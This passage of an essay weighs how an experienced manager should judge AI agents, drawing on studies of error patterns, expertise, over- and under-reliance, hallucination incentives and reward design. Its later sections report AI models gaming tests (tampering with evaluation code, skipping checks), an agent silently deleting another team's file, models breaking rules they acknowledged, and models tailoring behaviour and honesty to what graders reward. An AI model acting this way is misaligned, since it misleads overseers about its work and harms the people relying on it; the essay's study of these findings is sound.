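A pass is still decent evidence that the model can answer other self-contained written questions in the same field. But the logistics manager wants to know how often the agent's reports on closing a site leave out a cost that would change the decision. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues more generally that a benchmark score does not measure reliability. Assessing reliability requires first specifying who is using the model, under what conditions, and what counts as a failure. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) makes a similar point about a well-known test of expert knowledge. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, so a high score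 is almost no evidence of ability in project management or customer service.

### Do strange mistakes put people off?

If people judge AI by human standards, failures on easy tasks should damage their trust more than failures on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find this pattern but largely did not, as they report in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

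In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

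Bids may not be sensitive enough to settle the question. If the tool keeps performing as it did in the demonstration, going from one error in ten to five cuts the expected prize from 45 cents to 25, yet bids fell by only 6 cents, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. Anthis and colleagues also asked people before and after the task how useful they expected AI to be, and failures on easy diagrams did more harm to those expectations. There was a clear effect on bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors, they bid less if the errors had been on easy diagrams.

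Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's experience of a jagged AI depends partly on whether its abilities match what they expected. It also depends on how sure they are about what it can and can't do, which the researchers call clarity. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, but it rarely confuses people because they know this. In their experiment, the errors were concentrated in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and participants saw a summary of the results, so even the unexpected pattern was easy to notice.

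This could explain why their result differs from the one with the parenting chatbot, whose misreadings followed no pattern that a parent could see. A manager's experience with people may give her the wrong expectations at first, but this will do lasting harm only if the real pattern in the AI's mistakes is hard to see.

### Mistakes that look familiar

Schneier and Sanders themselves list several AI mistakes that a manager will have seen people make. Small changes in the wording of a request can produce very different answers, as they can in surveys of people. Models tend to give familiar names when a question calls for an obscure one. Some also use the middle of a long document less reliably than the beginning and end, although training on longer texts has reduced this. A manager who already checks whether colleagues have read the middle of a long file has good reason to check an AI system's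 work the same way.

Models also flag uncertainty more often than the essay suggests. In the Korea Times' test, the free version of ChatGPT marked 12 of its 46 mathematics answers as unconfirmed and got only two of the others wrong. The free version of Perplexity left two questions blank because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph. But it got a geometry question wrong without any warning, and reported only afterwards that it had not done a reliable calculation.

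Research on how well models predict their own failures is similarly mixed. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better* reports a study in which GPT-5 did barely better than chance at predicting which test questions it would fail. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a newer OpenAI model picked 100 mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of solving each one. The probabilities were badly wrong, but they were useful for ranking the problems. If this holds for ordinary work, a manager could learn something from asking an agent which parts of a report are most likely to be wrong, as long as she ignores any probabilities it gives.

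### Scattered or learnable

The best current evidence on simple mistakes comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions from Google that are easy for people and embarrassing for an AI to get wrong. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 86% on consistency, which required answering all four variants correctly on each of four attempts.

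These scores don't fairly represent simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. Nobody seems to have asked the raters to answer sixteen times, so there is no human consistency figure to compare with the 86%.

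The scores also show that the mistakes of the best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were concentrated in a small number of families, much as the mistakes of a person who is weak at calculus are concentrated in calculus. The model got 97.8% of single answers right. If its mistakes fell at random, it would have gotten all sixteen answers in a family right about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), but it did so for 92.4% of families.

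The mistakes were also largely of one type, with 73% of wrong answers across all the models coming from visual perception. In Faisal's breakdown, 31% of wrong answers involved positions, directions or paths in a picture, and 23% involved counting objects. These shares depend partly on how many picture questions the exam contains, but Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. If the agent counted the loading bays from a site plan or read a trend off a chart, the manager should therefore check the plan or chart herself, however good the rest of the report is.

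Other recent tests suggest that models have their own order of difficulty and largely share it with one another. *AutoformBench* (2026) gave nine models 341 tasks that involved putting advanced mathematics into a form a computer can check. All nine models solved 129 tasks, and none solved 59. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the stronger one solved at least 95% of the tasks the weaker one solved. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that when five or more models failed the same question about pictures, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. On some tests, the order resembles the human one. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, found that people and GPT-6 Astra both did worse on questions about whether objects were near something than on questions about which of them was closer, although GPT-6 Astra beat people on both kinds of question.

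An AI's mistakes may be harder to learn on long pieces of work, which are mostly what managers have to approve. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on real software engineering tasks and ran each task five times. Out of 699 combinations of model and task, only 26 earned full marks on every run and only 14 earned nothing on every run. The other 659 had partial or mixed results, so a manager could not simply sort the tasks into ones a model can do and ones it can't. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also had different strengths. Their scores on the same tasks had a correlation of only 0.42, and they were at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks, with each model ahead on some of them. A manager who had learned where one model was weak would have to learn the other's weaknesses separately.

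She might also have to start again when the developer releases a new version. Ray Dillinger, a reader who replied to Schneier and Sanders's essay, predicted that each generation of models would make different mistakes, partly because researchers would fix the ones that attracted attention. Spelling "strawberry", for example, is no longer much of a test. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what its user wanted, a problem he had thought was solved. This is one reviewer's impression, but it concerns the model with the best score on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. Someone who trusted Astra with simple things because of that score would still have been caught out.

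## The view that knowledge of the work carries over but seniority does not

A third view holds that knowledge of the work and seniority, which usually come together as experience, have different effects when a manager works with AI. A manager with thirty years in logistics, for example, knows a great deal about freight. She has also risen to a job in which she answers for other people's decisions, and she has come to trust her own judgement over most other people's. On this view, her knowledge of freight helps her direct an agent and recognise a good result, but her seniority makes her slower to accept one.

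Suppose the agent correctly recommends moving the warehouse's stock to two other depots. The manager knows both depots and could confirm in ten minutes that they have the space. But she will have to explain herself to the board if the move goes wrong, and she trusts her own figures more than anyone else's, so she spends two days redoing the analysis. Researchers call this under-reliance, which means rejecting or redoing correct AI output. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect output.

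### Command of the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated the user's expertise in each transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The ratings were based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them.

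Expertise here means knowing the task well, regardless of rank or years of service. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

A session was a verified success if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users at the intermediate level or above in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also gave up more often, failing without getting any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared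 with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparisons are between sessions on the same kind of work, of similar value and in the same month.

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. The logistics manager probably gained a working knowledge of freight within her first few years, so these figures suggest that the decades since have added only a little to her success with an agent.

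Expert users also got more from each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice prompt led to 5 actions and 600 words. An expert therefore has to write fewer instructions but has more to check after each one.

In sessions that produced code, people outside software did nearly as well as programmers, reaching verified success 29% of the time, against 34% for people in software jobs. Managers had the highest rate of any large occupation, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that management skills may transfer to directing an agent, as Mollick argues, or that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success. Since managers were only slightly ahead, a small difference in how often people say "that works" could account for their lead.

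The main result has a similar weakness, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and a passing test also counts as success. A session that goes badly may make its user look less expert than they are. However, the gap between novices and other users also appears on a looser measure that needs no hard evidence, so it is unlikely to come only from who asks for tests. On that measure, novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, and users from the intermediate level up did so in 91% to 92%. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the results.

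### Too little experience and too much

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, measured experience in years. They worked with a large Indian technology company whose IT support staff resolve "help tickets", requests to reset a password, grant network access or fix a security problem. The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool compared the text of each ticket with past tickets and listed the sets of instructions most likely to resolve it. The worker chose a set, corrected details such as the server address, and had the tool carry it out.

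In the experiment, 153 staff each had four hours to resolve about eight tickets. Most received four tickets to resolve by hand and nearly identical versions of them to resolve with the tool, so Allen and Choudhury could compare each person's results with and without it. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the staff this. Overall, they resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, a difference that could easily be chance.

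Results varied widely with experience, which the average does not show. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of tickets resolved when staff used the tool.

| Years of IT experience | All tickets | First attempt at each ticket only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | −21 | −29 |
| Over 3, up to 6 | +16 | −1 (not significant) |
| Over 6, up to 9 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | −5 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) |

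The right-hand column excludes tickets that a person had already handled the other way, since practice might have made them easier. Allen and Choudhury think this column confirms their main result, an inverted U in which the tool helps people with moderate experience most. But the gain for people with three to six years of experience disappears there. This comparison is rougher because it is between different people and uses about half the data. Still, only the six-to-nine-year group clearly gained on both measures.

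The least and most experienced staff both tended to reject correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. Anyone who didn't want to use the tool's suggestions could release the ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later. The least experienced staff released harder tickets, which took their colleagues an average of nine minutes longer than the ones they attempted. They told Allen and Choudhury that they didn't know what to do with them. The most experienced staff released tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted. When staff did attempt tickets with the tool, the more experienced resolved more of them. Ability to use the tool therefore seems to have kept growing with experience, even though willingness to use it did not. Allen and Choudhury call this part of their analysis exploratory because it compares different people with one another rather than each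 person with themselves.

In interviews, experienced staff gave two reasons for hesitating to rely on the tool. First, they trusted their own understanding of how the company's systems depended on one another, and the tool showed only a short label, such as "Start AWS Cluster", which gave them little reason to change their minds. A participant with 13 years' experience said that running the action without more information would mean acting blindly. Second, they felt accountable for the consequences. One said that a senior person has to consider what happens if a key server goes down, and that an inexperienced colleague would never think about this.

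The study's participants were between 23 and 35 years old, and the most experienced had 15 years in IT, well short of a thirty-year career. Staff rose through the company's three levels mainly by staying longer, so the most experienced people usually had the most responsibility. The results can't show whether experience or responsibility made them reluctant.

### Volume of work and seniority

For *Friend or Foe?* (2024), Wang, Gao and Agarwal built an AI system for medical chart coding, in which workers read patients' records and assign standard codes to the diagnoses and treatments. They studied its use at a publicly traded company and measured separately how much chart coding each worker had done and how senior the worker was.

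Workers who had done more of the task gained more from the AI, but senior workers gained less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues traced this to lower trust in the AI rather than to seniority itself, and they think broader responsibilities probably caused the distrust. In INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a press release about the study, Agarwal calls this a dilemma for employers: experience puts people in a better position to use AI, but senior staff who care about the organisation tend to avoid it because they see the risks.

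This result fits the third view closely, since one kind of experience raised the benefit of AI and another lowered it within the same workforce. But the company had not made people senior at random, so senior coders may have differed from junior ones in ways that also affected how much the AI could help them, such as how fast they already worked.

If responsibility causes the logistics manager's reluctance, anyone in her job would feel it, including a newly promoted thirty-year-old. The logistics manager might lose some of it if she went back to analysing depots for somebody else.

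### Discounting everyone's advice

Another possible cause is that experts don't take much advice from anyone. Allen and Choudhury point to a 2019 experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore, who compared professionals in US national security with members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. The professionals heavily discounted both, which made their forecasts less accurate. Because they weren't objecting to algorithms in particular, a better algorithm might not have changed their minds.

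The professionals may have been too sure of themselves, like Tetlock's political experts, who get little useful feedback in their field. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national-security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. People who are too confident in their own estimates will give too little weight to advice that contradicts them. A logistics manager learns every month what her freight cost, so she may be better at judging when someone else's figure deserves more weight than hers.

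In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely matched the quality of its advice. They were at the start of their careers but had taken courses on military technology and AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped but can't prove it. If it did, some early teaching about AI may be more useful than long service without it.

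### Advice from newer AI

The ticket tool matched text to a list of instructions, which is very different from an agent that writes a report and answers questions about it. Newer experiments suggest that people who consider themselves experts still reject good advice.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well. When the AI advised on every decision, people who rated their own financial skills highly switched to its recommendation 38% of the time in the last two decisions, compared with 73% for everyone else.

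That comparison overstates the harm. Each decision had two good options, and in the last two decisions the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Someone who had already picked the other good option lost nothing by keeping it. The cases where self-rated experts had first picked a poor option are more worrying. The experts accepted the advice in 57% of these cases early on but in only 41% later, although the AI had given them no bad advice in between.

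For another group, the AI sometimes displayed a message that no advice was available. Self-rated experts in this group accepted advice somewhat more often after the interruptions, rising from 61% to 67% when their first choice was poor. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep reconciling it with their own opinion. By their own estimate, though, reduced mental effort explains only about 2 percentage points of a 15-point rise in acceptance among self-rated experts in the last two decisions. The interruptions came at random, so the experts were not responding to an AI that withheld advice selectively.

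These participants were confident, but they were not required to be professionals. Physicians showed a milder version of the same reluctance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). When a physician's own answer was wrong and the language model's was right, the physician adopted the right answer 64% of the time. The rate was 77% with a supporting citation and 34% without one. The experienced IT staff had complained that their tool showed them only a label, and Allen and Choudhury predicted that a more transparent tool would meet less resistance. The physicians' results support that prediction, although citations also made them much more likely to accept wrong answers.

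### Programmers and their agents

In software, experience can have the opposite effect. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post published by the maker of the programming tool Cursor, Schulz (2025) describes research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago on tens of thousands of Cursor users. Senior developers were more likely than junior ones to accept code from Cursor's agent, while junior developers were more likely to accept its autocomplete suggestions for the next few words or lines. Each additional standard deviation of experience, or 6.6 years according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, was associated with an acceptance rate for agent code about 6% higher. If the average developer accepted half of the agent's changes, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%.

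RDEL adds that the difference remained after Sarkar accounted for role, sector and seniority. That fits the idea that experience with the work and seniority have separate effects. But accepting more code helps only if the code is good. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give better instructions, choose better-defined tasks or feel surer of their ability to evaluate the result. In the first two cases, they would accept more because they receive better code. In the third, they could be accepting more code of the same quality because they are more confident.

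The difference between autocompletion and agents may also explain why other research has found that AI helps junior developers more. MIT Sloan describes a study of three technology companies by Demirer and colleagues, in which less experienced developers were more likely to adopt an AI coding assistant and gained more from it. An assistant that helps people write code is most useful to those who find writing it hard. People who use an agent still have to plan the work and judge the result, and experienced developers have more practice at both. LeadDev reports that experienced developers also asked Cursor's agent for plans and explanations more often. Sarkar suggests that programming may be moving from typing code towards instructing and evaluating agents.

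Senior developers are still cautious about AI, however. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, senior staff said they turned to language models before documentation or colleagues noticeably less often than others did. Engineers at every level said they were careful about using a model's output directly. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers valued agents for their speed but still cared about software quality, especially correctness and readability. These developers could use agents carefully, but an IT worker who saw only a label could not do the same with his tool, because it gave him nothing to inspect.

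The logistics manager's position is closer to the developers' because she can ask the agent for its sources, open the spreadsheet and check the lease. The tool's design hardly justifies spending two days redoing a report she could have checked in ten minutes.

### When caution makes sense

She might reply that she has a good reason, because she will take the blame if the report is wrong. Suppose a suggestion has probability *p* of being right. Accepting it without further checks pays on average when:

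*p* × benefit if right > (1 − *p*) × harm if wrong

The ticket tool was correct about 90% of the time. If a correct suggestion saves half an hour, accepting suggestions saves time on average only if a wrong one wastes less than nine times as much, or four and a half hours. Running the wrong instructions on an important server could easily waste more than that. A worker who refused a correct suggestion for that server may have made a sensible decision, even though the caution turned out to be unnecessary. Allen and Choudhury measured only whether staff resolved each ticket, so their results don't account for any damage that caution might have prevented.

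If the experienced staff were weighing risks in this way, they should have been most likely to refuse suggestions on tickets where a mistake would do the most harm. Their refusals weren't concentrated on the hardest tickets, but a hard ticket is not necessarily a dangerous one. Changing permissions on a critical server may take only two minutes, yet an error there could be serious. To judge whether the refusals were sensible or stubborn, Allen and Choudhury would have needed to know which tickets could have brought down an important system.

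Even sensible caution can cost a company money, because the manager and her employer don't face the same consequences. The board will remember a warehouse that she closed by mistake, but nobody is likely to notice if she spends two days redoing a report that was already right. Her caution can therefore be rational for her even when the company gets less from the agent than it could.

Reputation can have the same effect even when no disaster is possible. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who predicts one of two outcomes after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and unskilled workers are less accurate. The boss doesn't know which kind of worker she has, but she sees both predictions and then the outcome. The company would do best if skilled workers used their own judgement and unskilled workers followed the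 algorithm. But then only skilled workers would override it, so overriding it would prove skill, and unskilled workers would have an incentive to do it too. As a result, unskilled workers in the model sometimes override the algorithm even though they know it is more accurate than they are.

In an invented example, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, an unskilled worker is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the algorithm is right in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.4), and only the worker is right in 12% (0.6 × 0.2). When they disagree, the algorithm is therefore right about 73% of the time. Each time the worker overrides it to look clever, the chance of a right decision falls from about 73% to 27%.

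The model probably describes ambitious juniors better than a manager with a thirty-year record, because it assumes that the boss does not know at first whether the worker is skilled. Her boss has had decades to find out. But if her company began to ask whether it still needed her judgement now that it had an agent, she might have to prove her skill again, and rejecting the agent's advice would be an obvious way to do it.

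Weitzner also cites research on bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, much like the hiring managers who overrode the applicant test. Weitzner acknowledges that some of this may be ordinary error rather than concern for reputation. The other 10% did better. All the judges were responsible for their decisions, so responsibility alone can't explain why so few were right to override the algorithm.

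## What AI systems are rewarded for, and which inferences about motive still hold

Like the manager, her junior colleague could lose something over a bad report. He would be in serious trouble if she found out that he had made up a figure, and she relies on this whenever she accepts one of his sources without looking it up. An AI agent has no job to lose, so she needs another reason to accept the same source from it.

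### What a source is worth

Suppose the junior colleague writes that the warehouse's rent is well above the local average, and cites a property firm's survey from March. Finding the survey took him an afternoon, and he could have invented it in a minute. If he weighed only the consequences, he would invent it when:

gain from inventing it > chance of detection × loss if detected

If the free afternoon is worth $200 to him and dismissal for fraud would cost him $200,000 over his career, inventing the survey pays only when the chance of detection is below one in a thousand. The manager doesn't need to know whether he is honest, because even a small chance that she or somebody else will look for the survey makes inventing it a very bad bet. The citation is therefore good evidence that the survey exists.

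His stakes help her much less with vaguer claims. If he writes that the landlord "seems open to negotiation" after one short phone call, nobody could prove him wrong and nobody would fire him for it, so the remark deserves little weight. Most people also have scruples and wouldn't invent a survey even if it were safe, but she can reason from his stakes even when she knows nothing about his character.

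The agent's citation alone is much weaker evidence that the survey exists than a person's would be, because the model would lose nothing if the survey turned out to be invented. The embarrassment would fall on the manager and her company, as it fell on a law firm whose court filing contained invented citations.

A manager can still ask about stakes if she asks what training rewarded. If inventing a source earned a higher score on average than admitting there was none, training made invention more likely. Whether it scored higher depended on how often the grader caught invented sources and how many points it deducted for them. A grader that checked the final answer but never looked up the sources would have left the habit in place, and checking more carefully today does little to change it.

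A manager can reason about the motives of the company that developed the model as she would about any supplier's. The company has a reputation to protect, and it decides what the model is scored on in training. It has good reason to train out mistakes that customers notice and complain about, but less reason to train out those they miss. This gives her some reassurance that the model won't invent surveys, whose existence anyone can check, but not that it will include a cost nobody thinks to ask about.

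### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models bluff, as students do in exams, because the marking rewards it. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the agent can't find the penalty for ending the lease early, and its best guess of $400,000 has a 60% chance of being right. On such a test, the guess would earn 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" would earn 0, so guessing would score better on average even with a 1% chance of being right.

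Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors. The instructions would name a confidence level, *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would still earn 0. If an answer has a probability *c* of being right, its average score is:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give 2, which doesn't match their formula.) The guess about the lease would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model would do better by answering "I don't know".

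Most human exams also reward guessing, and people bluff in them. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, people later learn from experience the value of admitting doubt. The junior colleague has probably given a meeting a confident figure and had to take it back. Models get little such correction from their tests. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, though perhaps less than it gave a fair answer containing invented facts.

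Managers should be careful about treating an AI system's precision as a sign of knowledge. A person who is unsure and could suffer for being wrong has good reason to say "somewhere around 400,000" or "I'd have to check". On a test, only the precise answer can score. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would have been safer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

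Models invent facts even before anyone marks their answers, because the first stage of training teaches them to produce plausible text, and some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough minimum for these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. A manager might reach a similar rule by common sense, since she would trust a new colleague more on the capital of France than on the terms of one warehouse's lease. An agent can look up the lease, but if the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess.

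Almost all successful training of models to reason step by step has used right-or-wrong rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that these rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. They had models state a confidence with each answer, and added a penalty to the reward equal to the squared gap between that confidence and the result. Tetlock and colleagues scored their political forecasters the same way.

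With this penalty, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average if the model states 100% confidence, and 0.36 if it states 60%. Training on this reward improved the accuracy of both the models' answers and their stated confidence. So an agent's hedges can be informative if its developer rewarded accurate ones. But the manager learned what her colleague's hedges mean by seeing which of his doubts turned out to be justified, and she can't assume the same words mean the same thing in the agent's report.

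### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Managers have long known that people rewarded for a score may neglect the goal behind it. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, includes the example of universities, which hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test results, those results may improve while teachers put less effort into whatever the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer sometimes does best to pay a flat salary, even when part of the work is easy to measure.

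Their diagnosis applies to AI almost unchanged, but their remedy, a flat salary, does not. It can work for people because many employees will do a reasonable job of tasks that carry no bonus. A flat score would teach a model nothing, because training works by favouring whatever scores higher. Developers therefore have to score something, and a manager who has run a bonus scheme will want to know what the score leaves out. SWE-bench, one of the tests on Kalai and colleagues' list, counts a change to a program as a success if it passes a set of automatic checks, even if the next programmer would find the code very hard to read.

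Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI raises its score without doing what the score's designers wanted. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on long tasks that offered natural shortcuts. A model could skip a step that verified its work, infer the answer from information near the task, or tamper with the code that evaluated the result. A warehouse manager will have seen human versions of all of these, such as a supervisor who signs off a stock count without walking the aisles, or copies last year's total.

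Models can learn to exploit flaws in their training without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training set-ups. In all four, models consistently learned to exploit the flaws as they improved. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove any of its own training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

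### How often AI agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares how often different models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had done well.

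Cheating rates vary widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A manager with a general opinion about whether AI cheats would be badly wrong about some of these models. After reading Kerr's article, she would have expected some cheating, but she couldn't have known from it whether cheating would occur in one run out of 125 or in most of them.

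Low cheating rates also matter more than they seem to. Gray Swan says, in the report on the tracker that TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes, that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. Suppose an agent meets 20 chances a day, each as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios. An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would then have about a 15% chance of cheating at least once a day (1 − 0.992^20), and one that cheats at 4.1% would have about a 57% chance. These figures are only illustrative, since real work probably offers fewer temptations than a test built around them. But a junior colleague who cheated every week or two would soon lose his job.

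Other tests have also found widespread cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how models behaved in cybersecurity tests with explicit rules, and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. None of the prompts specifically asked for cheating, but The Decoder reports that every leading model in the study tried to cheat. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed cases.

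Some AI systems have acknowledged a rule before breaking it. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. If a junior colleague wrote "I know we can't contact the landlord before the board meets", the manager would take it as a sign that he wouldn't contact the landlord early, because the message would make it much harder for him to plead ignorance afterwards. If an AI agent repeats a rule, the manager can conclude only that it has read the rule, not that it will follow it.

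Another common inference about people concerns character. Many managers would be slower to trust someone's sales figures after catching him padding his expenses. Gray Swan similarly says that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to bigger problems where the stakes are higher, and an Anthropic experiment gives this some support. According to The Decoder, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors, though nobody had taught it to.

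Managers usually respond to cheating by forbidding it, but The Decoder reports that strict instructions against reward hacking made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating after a strict prohibition also learns to ignore prohibitions. An employee who gets away with breaking a rule may learn the same thing, but employers don't usually reward the same violation thousands of times.

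### Playing to the evaluator

A manager with decades of experience has also met people who work out what the boss checks and do only that. If Mollick's comparison of AI to an intern is right, she'll see the same behavior in AI systems. When human raters score a model's answers, anything that makes them think better of an answer raises its reward, including agreement with what they already believed. Training can therefore produce this behavior without any hope of promotion.

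If a manager tells her junior colleague that she is inclined to close the warehouse, and he agrees, she gives his agreement little weight because he has an interest in pleasing her. She should also give an AI agent's agreement little weight, because training may have taught it to agree. Disagreement from either of them probably deserves more weight.

The best evidence that models can learn to try to satisfy whoever grades their work comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request indicates that the grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

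Models may not treat claims in a prompt as true, so Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained two copies of the same model on different documents. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded one style of code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy wrote in its graders' preferred style 70% of the time, for example, and the second copy wrote in that same style 20% of the time, the gap in the graders' favour would be 50 percentage points.

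They applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than more obedient to everyone.

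The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Early in training, the model's honesty depended only a little on what it had learned about the grader, but late in training it depended heavily on this. The tests used unfinished versions of a model that is now well out of date, so a manager can't use the results to predict how a current product will behave. They do show that a model can pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to be rewarded.

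This complicates the stakes argument. Such a model does respond to something like a stake, because it behaves better when it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour. Telling an agent that someone will check its sources might therefore help. But a person who fears dismissal has to worry about being found out long after handing in a report, and these experiments give no evidence that a model would stay careful once it predicted that nobody would grade its work.

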